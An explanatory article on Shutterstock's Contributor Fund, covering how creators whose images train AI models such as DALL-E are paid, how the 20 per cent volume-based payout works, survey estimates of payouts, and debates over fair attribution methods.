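# Shutterstock's Contributor Fund for creators whose work trains AI

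## What is the Contributor Fund, and why was it set up?

The Contributor Fund is a pool of money from which Shutterstock pays the people whose photographs, illustrations, videos and other files it licenses for training AI. Shutterstock is a New York stock agency that sells licences to ready-made pictures for advertisements, websites and magazines. Outside creators, whom the company calls contributors, upload the files and earn a share of each sale. Since 2021 Shutterstock has also licensed these files in bulk to AI developers as training datasets, and on 25 October 2022 it announced that contributors would get part of that revenue too. The fund receives a share of the dataset fees and a share of what customers pay to download images from Shutterstock's own AI generator. The company divides the money according to how much of the material in the datasets came from each contributor.

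Few creators were earning anything from AI training in 2022, and artists were protesting that developers had copied their work from the web without asking. *Shutterstock and OpenAI will team up to sell AI-generated stock images*, an article on the technology site Engadget, described Shutterstock's plan as the first major deal of its kind to include compensation. But Shutterstock's ordinary business gave its contributors other reasons to be wary.

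### Ordinary royalties and the 2020 change

A stock agency sells licences to use photographers' pictures. The photographer uploads a picture with metadata, which consists of a description, keywords and a category. A customer finds the picture by its keywords and buys a licence, and the agency pays the photographer part of the price as a royalty. The photographer keeps the copyright. Shutterstock's *Submitter Terms of Service Version 10*, which applied from February 2020 to September 2023, gave the company the right to license the file to its customers through any of its brands and platforms. One picture can therefore sell many times, usually for very little each time.

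Shutterstock tells its contributors that they earn a royalty of 15 to 40 per cent of the price, depending on their level. There are six levels, counted separately for images and videos. Contributors move up as their work is downloaded, and return to the lowest level every 1 January. The photography trade site Inside Imaging reports in *Pay cut for Shutterstock photographers* that the rate is 15 per cent for the first 100 images licensed in a year, 20 per cent up to 250, and 40 per cent only after 25,000.

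What this comes to in money depends on the customer's plan. Shutterstock's *Contributor Earnings Structure FAQ* gives the example of a subscription to 10 images a month for $49, which makes $4.90 an image. A contributor on the lowest level would earn about 74 cents from a download, and one on the highest $1.96. In the largest subscriptions the customer may pay only 20 or 30 cents an image. Forty per cent of 20 cents is 8 cents, so even a top-level contributor then gets the minimum payment of 10 cents, as the company explains in *Why am I still seeing $0.10 earnings at higher levels?*

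Until June 2020, Shutterstock paid contributors in four tiers based on their lifetime earnings. A newcomer got 25 cents when a subscriber downloaded an image, and someone who had earned more than $10,000 got 38 cents. Shutterstock announced the new percentages on its contributor forum on 26 May 2020, and they took effect on 1 June. It argued that a growing supply of images had pushed prices down, that some platforms now gave content away, and that basing pay on lifetime earnings was unfair to people making new work. It also conceded that the new structure would sometimes pay less than the old one.

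Contributors were furious. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock Unveiled a New Royalty Structure, and Photographers are Furious* (2020) suggests that they might have accepted the percentages alone without much trouble, but resented losing the standing they had built up over years. Before the change, Richard Whitcombe, an underwater photographer with over 14,000 images on the site, guessed that most people would lose more than half their income for much of the year. Early sales also pointed to lower earnings. One photographer told Inside Imaging that downloads which used to bring 25 to 38 cents were now bringing 10 to 17. Tony McAulay, who had averaged about 3,000 sales a year, watched for two days and then switched off his portfolio.

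A new group of photographers, illustrators and filmmakers, the Stock Coalition, asked contributors to disable their accounts for at least a week from 15 June, as PetaPixel reported in *New Stock Coalition Calls for ‘Global Shutdown’ of Shutterstock Portfolios* (2020). A petition by Korkmaz, *Object to the decline in Shutterstock's Contributor new earnings policy*, drew 10,595 supporters. Change.org now labels it a "Victory", although Shutterstock never went back to the old rates, and the six levels and the January reset still apply. When Shutterstock introduced a new kind of payment in 2022, it was addressing people who had seen it change their pay at less than a week's notice and keep the new terms despite the protest.

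### Licensing files as training data

By then the new business, which Shutterstock calls data licensing, was more than a year old. Shutterstock launched its datasets in July 2021 for companies working on computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises what is in an image. Each dataset contains files on a theme, such as food, wildlife or road traffic, along with their metadata. The uses Shutterstock lists include searching a phone's photo library, developing self-driving cars, removing violent posts from social media and, last on the list, generating new images from text.

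The metadata is a large part of what such a customer pays for. A text-to-image model learns which words go with which shapes from images that already have words attached. Contributors had been writing those words for years so that buyers could find their work. Shutterstock may add labels from its own software and, in some cases, the place where a picture was taken or the broad age, gender and ethnicity of the people in it. It withholds the names of contributors and human models. The licence allows the customer to train machine-learning systems on the files, but not to publish the files or put them in an advertisement.

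An ordinary royalty is paid when a customer buys a particular image, so it doesn't fit the sale of training data. A developer pays one sum for a large set of files, and afterwards nobody can easily tell how much any one photograph contributed to the model. Shutterstock cites the collective nature of these contributions as its reason for sharing revenue across a pool.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was an early customer. From 2021 it bought images and metadata to help build DALL-E, its system for generating pictures from written descriptions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said, "The data we licensed from Shutterstock was critical to the training of DALL-E." He was quoted in the press release for the October announcement (Shutterstock, 2022), which was meant to promote the two companies' deal. Altman gave no figures and did not say which version of DALL-E he meant. Still,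 he had little reason to exaggerate OpenAI's dependence on a supplier, and his statement made it hard to argue afterwards that the contributors' work had been incidental.

According to Freethink's *Shutterstock will sell AI images*, the creators of the licensed images seemingly did not hear of the sale to OpenAI at the time and were not offered a share. Shutterstock says it posted information about datasets on its help pages in July 2021. It says in its FAQ on AI content that the first earnings from the OpenAI datasets reached contributors in the last quarter of 2022, which means the sales came before the scheme for sharing the proceeds.

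### The announcement of 25 October 2022

In the summer of 2022, people began offering pictures from DALL-E 2 and similar tools for sale on stock sites. Getty Images, Shutterstock's main rival, banned such pictures in September over copyright worries, and Shutterstock seemed to be removing some as well. But in October Shutterstock announced that customers would soon be able to generate images with DALL-E 2 on its own site, that it would pay contributors through a fund, and that nobody could upload images made with other AI tools.

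A Shutterstock spokesperson explained the company's reasoning in an article from the technology site The Verge, which the Zimbabwe Independent reprinted as *Shutterstock will start selling AI-generated stock imagery with help from OpenAI*. Because AI models draw on the work of many artists, the spokesperson said, no individual can own what a model produces, and the company should instead "compensate the many artists who were involved". In the press release, Shutterstock called AI-generated content "the cumulative effort of its contributing artists".

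This argument for payment is weaker than it first looks, because if nobody in particular owns a picture, that could equally be a reason to pay everyone who had a hand in it or to pay no one. The case for payment depends on a judgement that it is fair for people whose work helped build a profitable tool to get some of the profit. Many readers will share that judgement, but it covers more people than the fund does. In a later release on legal protection for business customers, Shutterstock described its generator as the product of hundreds of millions of assets "including from Shutterstock", which implies that some came from elsewhere. An illustrator whose drawings reached the model by another route is also one of the "many artists" but has no claim on the fund.

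The company defended the ban on outside AI images on similar grounds. It said that contributors must be able to prove they own what they upload, which they cannot do with AI images. It also said that it cannot check which model made an image, so it cannot know whether the artists whose work trained it were paid. Shutterstock admits in its FAQ that the policy may seem contradictory. That objection has some merit, because images that customers make with Shutterstock's generator go into its library for other customers to license, while contributors cannot upload similar images made elsewhere. The Verge pointed out that the ban also steered customers towards the DALL-E tool. The two motives could both be real, since Shutterstock knows whom to pay when customers use its own generator and also earns the fee.

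The Verge was more sceptical about the fund. Its reporter thought that Shutterstock saw no legal obligation to pay people whose work trained DALL-E, and took the fund as a sign that the company expected criticism and damage to its reputation. The article quotes nobody at Shutterstock to confirm this inference, but the circumstances support it. Buying or scraping images for training seemed to be lawful in the United States at the time, the contributors' terms already gave the company broad rights, and Shutterstock offered to share revenue on the same day that it publicised its expanded partnership with OpenAI. The Verge also noted an obvious grievance, that DALL-E's pictures would now compete on the same site with the people whose work had helped to train it.

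The fairness argument may still have been sincere. After the 2020 boycott, Shutterstock could easily have believed that its contributors deserved a share and also feared what they would do without one. The argument did not persuade everyone. Artnet News, in *Shutterstock Has Inked a Deal With DALL-E’s Creator*, described the deal as promising little to photographers.

### From the image generator to 2026

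The generator went live in the first half of 2023. It ran on DALL-E 2, and Shutterstock built it with LG AI Research, the South Korean group's laboratory, according to *Shutterstock's New Generative AI Tool Will Pay Artists*. LG had become a dataset partner in November 2022. In January 2023, Shutterstock gave contributors a setting to keep their files out of future datasets. In June, it began accepting files solely for datasets, including ones its reviewers would have rejected for the ordinary marketplace.

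On 11 July, Shutterstock (2023) announced a new six-year agreement with OpenAI. The earlier deal had covered images and their metadata. The new one added the video and music libraries, and in return gave Shutterstock priority access to OpenAI's newest technology. In the same release, the company also named NVIDIA and Meta as partners and said the fund had by then paid hundreds of thousands of artists.

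By this point the fund had also become a selling point. Shutterstock mentioned it when offering large customers an indemnity, a promise to cover them against legal claims over images from the generator. Customers worried about lawsuits have a reason to prefer data whose creators have agreed to terms and been paid, so apart from what Shutterstock owes contributors, paying them helps it sell datasets.

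The Contributor Fund is for images that Shutterstock cannot trace to a particular contributor. In August 2023, the company introduced AI editing tools that let customers extend or alter an existing photograph before licensing it. The result is based largely on that one photograph, so its contributor receives the whole royalty and the fund receives none.

Shutterstock most recently expanded its datasets on 19 March 2026, adding templates, fonts, long-form video, podcasts and scientific images (Shutterstock, 2026). It named as customers OpenAI, the image and video generator companies Black Forest Labs and Runway, and the voice company ElevenLabs. Developers can start with a research licence for experiments, which costs less upfront, and move to a commercial one when they deploy a model. Contributors can now make new material specifically for AI training, or do paid tasks such as labelling and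 scoring images, according to Shutterstock's *Turn your creativity into income*.

The revenue behind the Contributor Fund has become less steady. Shutterstock reports data licensing within a wider category, "Data, Distribution, and Services", whose double-digit growth drove the company's record revenue in 2025 (Shutterstock, 2026, February annual results). In the second quarter of 2026, the category brought in $56.1 million, 16 per cent less than a year earlier (Shutterstock, 2026, August results). That summer, Getty Images abandoned a $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock after a regulatory obstacle in the United Kingdom (Ray, 2026, *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*). In the third quarter, the category's revenue fell 76 per cent to $15.8 million, according to an automated summary of the company's filing, secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to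 $173.9M* (2026). That implies about $66 million in the same quarter of 2025.

Timing may explain some of that drop. Shutterstock had warned in August that data revenue varies from quarter to quarter depending on when metadata licences are delivered, and the timing of a single large delivery can make a quarter look good or terrible. But contributors receive a percentage of what dataset customers pay, so if the fall lasts, the fund will shrink too.

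## How is a contributor's payment worked out?

Contributors together receive 20 per cent of what Shutterstock earns from data licensing, which Shutterstock calls a "20% average corporate royalty rate" on its help page about the fund. The company gave no figure when it announced the fund in October 2022. Freethink could not tell what percentage creators would get, and ForkLog's *Shutterstock to start selling AI-generated images* reported that the company would announce the amount closer to the launch of its image generator.

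The generator is the fund's other source of money. A spokesperson told The Verge (2022) that contributors would share in downloads of "all AI-generated content produced on our platform". That seems to include later sales of those images from Shutterstock's library. The "Contributor Fund" column of the earnings page shows each contributor's share from both sources as a single sum.

### From the licence fee to the payment

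For a dataset licence, the published rule comes to this:

payment = 20% × R × (v ÷ V)

R is the revenue Shutterstock receives for the licence, v is the volume of one contributor's files and metadata in the dataset, and V is the dataset's total volume.

In an invented example, an AI developer pays $10 million for a dataset of 100 million files, and every file counts equally. The contributors' share is $2 million. A photographer with 2,000 files in the dataset supplied 0.002 per cent of it and so earns $40, or 2 cents a file.

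The 2 cents is a fifth of the 10 cents that the developer paid per file. If the same $10 million had bought 200 million files, each would have earned 1 cent. Sales make no difference under this rule, so a picture that customers have downloaded 10,000 times earns the same 2 cents as one that nobody has bought.

Shutterstock could not apply its 10-cent minimum for ordinary downloads here, since paying 10 cents for each of 100 million files would use up the developer's whole fee. A file licensed for a dataset stays on the ordinary market, and it can earn again if Shutterstock puts it in another dataset. But dataset licences don't count towards the yearly total that decides which of the six royalty levels a contributor is on, so the photographer with 2,000 files in the example could still be on the lowest level afterwards.

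Some files cannot earn anything from datasets. Shutterstock leaves out its Offset collection, its premium "Select" videos and its premier editorial pictures. Editorial pictures show news and real events, and customers generally may not use them in advertising. Shutterstock may include other editorial files where the training fits the rules for editorial use. An eligible file earns money only if it is picked for a dataset. Shutterstock assembles each dataset by hand to suit the customer, so a contributor with 10,000 wildlife photographs gets nothing when a carmaker licenses pictures of road traffic.

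### What the published rules leave open

The word "average" in the 20 per cent rate is ambiguous. It could mean that contributors have different rates that average 20 per cent, perhaps the same 15 to 40 per cent they get on ordinary sales. The photographer in the example would then earn $30 at the lowest level and $80 at the highest. Or it could mean that everyone gets 20 per cent, and that Shutterstock took the figure from its average royalty on sales to corporate customers.

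The flat rate seems more likely. Shutterstock says that individual shares are proportionate to volume, and they wouldn't be if they also depended on a contributor's level. Pond5, a video marketplace in the Shutterstock group, pays its contributors a flat 20 per cent of net revenue from datasets, compared with 30 or 40 per cent for ordinary video sales (Pond5, 2025). But Pond5's contributor agreement covers only its own contributors, and Shutterstock has not explained its own wording.

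It is also unclear what the 20 per cent applies to. On its help page, Shutterstock promises a share of "the entire contract value" and, two sentences later, a percentage of the revenue received. Pond5 first deducts taxes, refunds, uncollectible sums and payment-processing fees. Shutterstock's *Submitter Terms of Service* (2020), which applied when the fund began, allowed similar deductions from ordinary percentage royalties. These deductions are probably minor for a contract with a large AI company.

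The other items in the contract could matter more. Shutterstock now sells data with services such as labelling and model evaluation, so it may have to decide how much of a combined fee counts as data revenue. Its priority access to OpenAI's technology also has value, but it isn't money the company can pass on, and Shutterstock doesn't mention such benefits in its published rule.

How Shutterstock measures "volume" could also change payments a good deal. Datasets can now contain anything from photographs and fonts to videos and podcasts, and Shutterstock doesn't say whether an hour of video counts as one file or many. Suppose that 10 million of the 100 million files in the invented dataset are videos, and that each video counts as five images. The total is then 140 million units, so an image earns about 1.4 cents and a video about 7.1 cents. The photographer's 2,000 images earn $28.57 instead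 of $40.

Shutterstock uses weights of this kind for its Unlimited plan, whose subscribers pay a monthly fee for unlimited downloads. The company shares half of the plan's net revenue among contributors. According to *Unlimited Downloads Subscriber Share*, each type of content carries a number of "item points". If a subscriber brings in $39 and downloads 20 points' worth of content, contributors share $19.50, and the creator of a 3-point item gets $2.92. Shutterstock gives no comparable example for the Contributor Fund.

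Metadata raises the same problem. The rule counts "content and metadata", which may only mean that a file's description and keywords are included with it. If the amount of metadata does affect the payment, someone who wrote 50 keywords for each picture should earn more than someone who wrote ten. Shutterstock would also have to decide how to treat the labels its own software adds.

Shutterstock could divide each licence fee among the people in that dataset, or it could add up all the fees and divide the total by all the files. Its published wording fits both methods. Suppose that in the same period as the $10 million deal, a second developer pays $1 million for a set of 1 million medical photographs. Each medical photograph earns 20 cents if Shutterstock treats the deals separately, but about 2.2 cents if it combines them. A photographer with 2,000 pictures in the medical set would therefore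 earn $400 under the first method and about $44 under the second. For the Unlimited plan, Shutterstock treats each subscriber separately, so that their money goes to the people whose work they used. The same reasoning would favour treating each dataset separately.

Shutterstock gives no percentage for downloads of images made with its AI generator, and the 20 per cent rate refers only to data licences. *Shutterstock's New Generative AI Tool Will Pay Artists* described the contributors' share of each fee as unspecified, but said that the number of images a contributor had in the training dataset would determine their part of that share.

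This should mean people whose files did not train the generator get none of the generator money. TurboSquid, Shutterstock's marketplace for 3D models, tells its contributors that their work is not part of the generator, but it pays them for dataset licences through the same fund. Shutterstock presumably separates generator income from dataset income before paying anyone, but it hasn't described how.

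Contributors cannot work any of this out from their own accounts, because the earnings page doesn't list the files in each dataset. A payment of $40 could come from 2,000 files at 2 cents or from 400 files at 10 cents. Shutterstock says it keeps an internal database of every file in every dataset since the business began, and uses it to pay contributors. It says it doesn't list the files because its datasets are customised and can't be bought on its website. That justifies showing them separately from ordinary downloads, but does little to justify leaving them out. Customers may well want their prices kept secret, but Shutterstock could tell contributors which files it had licensed without naming a customer or a price.

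Still, because Shutterstock has committed to the volume rule, its contributors at least know that a larger share of a dataset should mean a larger payment. By contrast, when Pond5 licenses a group of works together, its contract lets it divide the money on whatever basis it considers fair, in its "sole good faith discretion".

### When the money arrives

In October 2022, Shutterstock said that it would pay contributors every six months. Its help page, last updated in October 2024, now says that it distributes the money "periodically as the fund accumulates significant revenue". The page doesn't define "significant" or set a maximum wait. TurboSquid tells its contributors to expect payments every three to six months.

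There is a practical case for the looser timetable, because data revenue comes in unevenly and it makes little sense to divide a small sum among a very large number of accounts. But a contributor who receives nothing can't tell whether Shutterstock licensed none of their files or hasn't distributed the money yet. Under a fixed timetable, they would know once the due date passed that no payment was coming for that period.

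Sums appear in the "Contributor Fund" column before Shutterstock pays them out. *How do I get paid for my work?* describes the monthly cycle for ordinary earnings. Shutterstock adds up the previous month's earnings at the start of each month and pays by the 15th, through PayPal, Payoneer or Skrill. The contributor needs an approved tax form and a balance above the minimum payout, and Shutterstock may deduct tax. A balance below the minimum carries over until later earnings raise it enough.

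When the fund began, the minimum payout was $35. The photographer in the example would have cleared it with $40, but someone with 500 files in the same dataset would have had $10 and needed other sales to reach it. Under the terms at that time, contributors who closed an account below the minimum lost the balance, and they had no right to earnings that accrued after Shutterstock disabled the account. Months can pass between a licence and the fund's payment for it, and the terms didn't specify whether such earnings accrued when the customer paid or when Shutterstock divided the pool. It was therefore unclear what someone who left between the two would get.

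### Is payment by volume fair?

Shutterstock considers its payments fair. Its principles for responsible AI, published in November 2023, include "Royalties that compensate artists fairly" (Shutterstock, 2023). In support, the company repeated that the fund had paid hundreds of thousands of artists. That figure shows how widely the money was spread, but not whether each person received the right amount. The principles also include "Transparency by default", but under that heading the company discusses labelling AI images and recording where they came from, not how it calculates payments.

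In *Is there a way to pay content creators* (2023), Brendan Murphy, a lecturer in digital media at CQUniversity in Australia, questions whether anyone can work out the right amount. He explains that training turns a collection of images into a web of abstract data points. Even when a model has learned to link a particular image with a label, he argues, nobody can meaningfully trace what it later produces back to that image. Murphy calls Shutterstock's shared pool perhaps the simplest solution so far, but he points out that compensation is not the same as fair compensation. He expects the hardest disputes to be about how much each person added to what the model has learned, and there may never be an accurate way to measure that.

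Researchers have made some progress on measuring how much each contributor's data improves a model. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes a method for diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators. It uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint gain. A contributor's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding that person's data to different combinations of other people's data.

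Payment by the Shapley method can differ greatly from payment by number of files. In an invented example, Anna and Ben each supply 1,000 very similar photographs of sunsets. Either set alone improves a model by 6 points, but both together improve it by only 8. Carla supplies 100 photographs of a rare beetle, which add 4 points whatever else is in the dataset. Anna's photographs add 6 points if they come before Ben's and 2 if they come after, so her average is 4. Ben and Carla also average 4, so the Shapley method would pay each of the three a third. Payment by volume would give Anna and Ben about 48 per cent each and Carla less than 5.

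Payment by volume favours large portfolios, including those full of near-copies. The alternative takes a lot of computing, because even 20 contributors can form more than a million combinations, and Murphy puts the number of Shutterstock contributors at about two million. *An Efficient Framework* reduces the computing by using a slimmed-down model and testing only some of the combinations, but the result is an estimate.

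Other methods start from a finished picture and look for the training images that influenced it most. Several of them measure visual similarity, but a training image can resemble the output without having caused it, as *Content ARCs* (2025) points out. According to the paper, tracing real causes through datasets of billions of files is an unsolved problem. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) presents a way to rank training images by influence with less computation, but the ranking doesn't show how large each influence was. To divide a fee, Shutterstock would need to know how much more one image mattered than another.

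Murphy's claim that nobody can trace a picture's influence now looks too strong in general, but it remains close to the truth for a company that has to pay very large numbers of people. Poor measurement is also an economic reason to keep payments simple. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), which studies AI-generated music, finds that platforms do best to pay royalties based on influence when they can measure it precisely, and fixed fees when they can't. It concludes that current methods for audio are too noisy for musicians with highly recognisable styles, who would otherwise gain from such royalties. An illustrator with an unmistakable style may be in a similar position at Shutterstock, because the volume rule doesn't reward distinctiveness.

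Adobe uses a different substitute for influence. It trains its Firefly image generator on files from contributors to its stock agency, Adobe Stock, and has paid them a Firefly bonus each year since 2023. The bonus paid on 17 September 2026 depended on how many of a contributor's files Adobe had considered for training in the 12 months to 2 June, and on how many times customers had licensed those files in that period. If two photographers each had 2,000 eligible files, but one sold 5,000 licences and the other 50, the first could expect a larger bonus. Shutterstock's rule would pay them equally if all their files were in the same dataset.

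Counting sales keeps contributors from raising their payment much by uploading hundreds of pictures that nobody wants. But designers choose pictures for reasons other than their usefulness in training. Carla's beetle photographs might sell twice a year and still be among the few from which a model could learn what the beetle looks like. Popular contributors also get a larger bonus for sales that have already earned them royalties.

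Adobe reveals even less than Shutterstock about how it calculates payments. It pays the bonus at its own discretion and doesn't disclose a percentage of revenue or the relative weight of files and sales. This may be partly because it trains its own model and so has no outside customer's fee to divide. Adobe did make small bonuses easier to withdraw by lowering Adobe Stock's minimum withdrawal from the usual $25 to $1 for three months for everyone who received the 2026 bonus.

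## How much has the fund paid?

The fund probably paid out a few million dollars in May 2023, judging by figures that a stock photographer collected from his colleagues. Shutterstock announced that year roughly how many people it had paid, but not how much. Its accounts imply that contributors could have earned at most roughly $11 million from dataset licences in the second quarter of 2026 and $3 million in the third.

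When Shutterstock announced the fund, it could not say how much contributors might receive, Artnet News reported. An anonymous UK photographer told Artnet that Shutterstock "already offers pennies per sale" and that "fake imagery" would further debase professionals' work. The photographer also worried about "competing with bots for sales". On that view, even a decent payment could leave contributors worse off if customers generated pictures instead of buying photographs.

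### A survey of the May 2023 payout

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer who blogs in German, asked 58 other photographers how much they had received from the fund and how many images they had on Shutterstock. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* reported his results. The average portfolio had 6,343 images, but a few very large portfolios can raise an average, and the median was 2,112. The average payment per image was $0.0078 and the median was $0.0069. Kneschke's own payment per image fell between the two.

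At the median rate, a photographer with the median portfolio would have received $14.57, less than half the $35 minimum payout that applied when the fund began. The highest payment per image was 3.78 cents, to someone with 1,480 images, for a total of about $56.

These rates are averaged over every image in a portfolio, whether or not Shutterstock had licensed it for training, so the payment per licensed image must have been higher. If Shutterstock had licensed a third of someone's images, 0.69 cents per portfolio image would mean about 2.1 cents per licensed image. Differences in the share licensed may also explain why one fairly small portfolio earned so much.

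Ordinary sales were worth much more. *Die Shutterstock-Quartalszahlen sind da*, on Kneschke's blog Alltag eines Fotoproduzenten, reports that Shutterstock took in just under $174 million from downloads in the first quarter of 2024 and had 888 million files in its library, which is about 20 cents a file. At royalties of 15 to 40 per cent, contributors would have earned 3 to 8 cents a file that quarter, or 6 to 16 cents in half a year. The fund's 0.69 cents would have added roughly 4 to 12 per cent to that, though the two figures come from different years.

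### How good is the $4.24 million estimate?

To estimate the whole payout, Kneschke multiplied the median payment by the 615 million images that Shutterstock reported having in its library:

$0.0069 × 615,000,000 ≈ $4.24 million

This assumes that the whole library earned as much per image as the median photographer in the survey. But Kneschke's sample was not random, and his respondents had far more pictures than most people who upload to stock sites. According to an older post on Alltag eines Fotoproduzenten, about 15 per cent of photographers on Adobe Stock had more than 100 images. Someone with 100 images on Shutterstock would have earned 69 cents at the median rate. Committed photographers may also write fuller keywords or cover more useful subjects, and if so, Shutterstock may have picked a larger share of their images than of the rest of the library.

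A median is also a poor basis for a total. Suppose one photographer has 10,000 images and earns 0.3 cents on each, a second has 1,000 and earns 0.7 cents, and a third has 1,000 and earns 2 cents. Together they receive $57. Multiplying the median rate of 0.7 cents by all 12,000 images gives $84, and using the simple average of the three rates gives $120. Both answers are too high because the biggest portfolio earned the least per image. In a different group, they could be too low. The sound method is to divide the group's total payments by its total number of images, then multiply by the number of images in the library. With Kneschke's average instead of his median, the estimate for the library would be $4.8 million.

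Some images may have been added too late to earn anything. Shutterstock's library grew by 176 million images in the last quarter of 2022 and by 15 million in the first quarter of 2023, according to Kneschke's blog. He suspected that many of the 176 million were AI-generated, and thought that Shutterstock's purchase of Pond5 might account for some of them. The images added in those two quarters could not have been in the datasets that OpenAI bought in 2021, and they had little time to get into any others before May. If none of these images earned anything and the other 424 million earned the median rate, the payout was about $2.9 million.

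Kneschke's calculation leaves out videos, of which Shutterstock had about 45 million by the end of 2022. Any payments for them would add to the total.

The estimate fits what else is known about the business. At Shutterstock's 20 per cent rate, a $4.24 million payout would correspond to about $21 million in dataset fees, ignoring any income from the image generator. The company took in roughly $40 million from everything other than downloads in the first quarter of 2024, so it could easily have earned $21 million in dataset fees over about half a year. PetaPixel asked Shutterstock to confirm Kneschke's numbers but had received no response when it published. A payout of a few million dollars seems credible to me, but only as a rough size, so the digits after the decimal point mean very little.

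### Was it a fair amount?

Kneschke compared his estimate with Shutterstock's reported sales of over $215 million and net income of over $32 million, and concluded that the payout was a minor expense for the company. He did not consider two-thirds of a cent per image, twice a year, sufficient and fair compensation for the use of his pictures in AI.

The comparison with total sales doesn't show much, because most of that money came from ordinary downloads, which earn their own royalties. The stronger complaint is that Shutterstock keeps 80 cents of every dollar a dataset customer pays. But even if Shutterstock had passed on the entire fee, the median photographer in the survey would have received only about $73 instead of $14.57. The payments are small mainly because developers pay little for each image and the money is spread over so many images. Someone who thinks $73 is also too little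 for 2,112 photographs is objecting to the price of training data, or to the sale itself.

Later articles have attributed Kneschke's figures to the wrong contract. PhotographyTalk's *The Shutterstock FTC Settlement Is the Smaller Scandal. Contributors Got Burned First* (2026) attributes the payment of $0.0078 per image to the expanded OpenAI deal of July 2023, but the payout came in May, two months before Shutterstock announced that deal. Some of the money may still have come from OpenAI. Freethink reported at the fund's launch that creators whose images OpenAI licensed in 2021 were due a share of that earlier contract.

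PhotographyTalk also calculates that a contributor with 10,000 images "in the dataset" would get about $78 for licensing an entire portfolio to OpenAI. This calculation uses Kneschke's rate, which was per image in the portfolio, not per image in the dataset. The rate also covered a single payout from a fund that pools several customers' fees, so it can't be used to work out the price of a six-year licence to one customer.

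### How many people were paid?

Shutterstock's own figures for 2023 are counts of artists. On 6 July, in its release on legal protection for business customers, Shutterstock said that the fund had "to date" compensated hundreds of thousands of artists for their part in training its generative technology, "with anticipated payments to millions more". It repeated the count five days later, when it announced the new OpenAI agreement. On 9 November, it gave the same figures in almost the same words in its principles for responsible AI. The November version left out the July statement that artists were receiving continuing royalties from newly generated images.

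The unchanged count does not show that payments had stalled. The fund was then paying every six months, so the next payout after May would have been due in November, and Shutterstock may not have made it by the 9th. The count could also have risen a lot without the wording changing, since 200,000 and 900,000 are both "hundreds of thousands".

Kneschke's estimate and the count together give a rough average payment. If $4.24 million went to 200,000 people, the average was about $21, and if it went to 900,000, it was less than $5. The true average for that payout could be higher, because Shutterstock counted everyone it had paid since the fund began, and some of them may have received nothing in May. "Compensated" may also mean either that people received the money or only that it appeared in their accounts. With sums this small, many of them could have been waiting to reach the minimum payout.

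The promise of payments to "millions more" is harder to reconcile with the number of Shutterstock contributors, which Murphy put at about two million in 2023. Even if the fund had paid only 200,000 of them, fewer than two million would have remained. Shutterstock may have been counting people who would join later, or using a larger total than Murphy did.

### What the accounts reveal about later years

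Shutterstock includes data licensing in a broader category, "Data, Distribution, and Services", so 20 per cent of that category's quarterly revenue is a rough ceiling on what contributors could have earned from dataset licences in that quarter.

| Quarter | Category revenue | 20 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $39.7 million | $7.9 million |
| Q2 2025 | $67.2 million | $13.4 million |
| Q3 2025 | about $66 million | about $13 million |
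| Q1 2026 | $21.0 million | $4.2 million |
| Q2 2026 | $56.1 million | $11.2 million |
| Q3 2026 | $15.8 million | $3.2 million |

The $15.8 million figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from an automated summary by secwatch.observer, but the summary's numbers are at least consistent with one another and with Shutterstock's earlier release. The summary lists $158.1 million for ordinary content, which brings the total to the reported $173.9 million. Adding the $421.0 million that Shutterstock reported for the first half of the year gives $594.9 million, which matches the other revenue figure in the summary.

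Revenue from the category had already fallen 47 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Shutterstock, and partly recovered in the second before the 76 per cent fall in the third. These figures are compared with a strong 2025. Shutterstock (2025) said that the timing of data deals had helped its second quarter that year, and it credited the fast-growing category with lifting the whole company's revenue by 4 per cent in the third. Over the first three quarters, the category's revenue fell 46 per cent, from about $173 million in 2025 to about $93 million in 2026. The ceiling on data royalties fell with it, from about $35 million to under $19 million.

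Royalties were probably well below these ceilings, because some of the category's revenue comes from services for which Shutterstock owes contributors nothing. Kneschke wrote on Alltag eines Fotoproduzenten that Shutterstock usually has to pass on even less in these areas than it does for ordinary downloads. However, the 20 per cent may be only an average, and the ceilings exclude the fund's income from the image generator, a figure Shutterstock doesn't publish.

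The ceilings also do not show how much contributors received in a given quarter. Shutterstock lets money build up in the fund before distributing it, so contributors could receive a large payment in a poor quarter from licences the company had delivered months earlier.

Even so, the accounts suggest that Kneschke's rate may be out of date. The ceiling for the first half of 2025 was about $21 million, five times his estimate for the May 2023 payout. Spread over the 888 million files Shutterstock had in early 2024, that would be 2.4 cents a file. The same calculation for the first half of 2026 gives 1.7 cents, or about $37 for a portfolio of 2,112 files. These are upper limits on the average, so the fund is unlikely to have become a substantial income for most contributors, though one whose files were in a well-paid dataset could have earned much more.

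Shutterstock's balance sheet has a line called "Contributor royalties payable", which records what the company owes on a particular day, not what it has paid over a quarter. Kneschke divided it by revenue from downloads as if it were the amount paid. He got a contributors' share of only 4 to 9 per cent and asked his readers whether he had made a mistake. The amount owed rose from $94.2 million at the end of 2025 to $98.3 million in June 2026, although revenue was falling. Fund money awaiting distribution could be part of the reason, but so could ordinary royalties in accounts below the minimum payout, and Shutterstock does not report the two separately.

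The Artnet photographer feared losing sales, and the accounts show that revenue from ordinary content fell 19 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, by about $37 million. At royalty rates of 15 to 40 per cent, that would have cost contributors between $5.6 million and $14.8 million, more than the $3.2 million ceiling on data royalties for the quarter. When content revenue fell by a similar amount in the second quarter, Shutterstock mainly blamed weakness in attracting new customers. Some of those customers may now be generating their pictures with AI, but the company has not given a figure.

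## Did contributors agree, and can they opt out?

Contributors agreed to general terms that gave Shutterstock wide rights over their files, but Shutterstock did not ask them specifically about AI training. From 2021 it included eligible files in data licensing by default, and it added an opt-out only in January 2023. The opt-out covers future datasets, but not files Shutterstock has already delivered or models developers have already trained.

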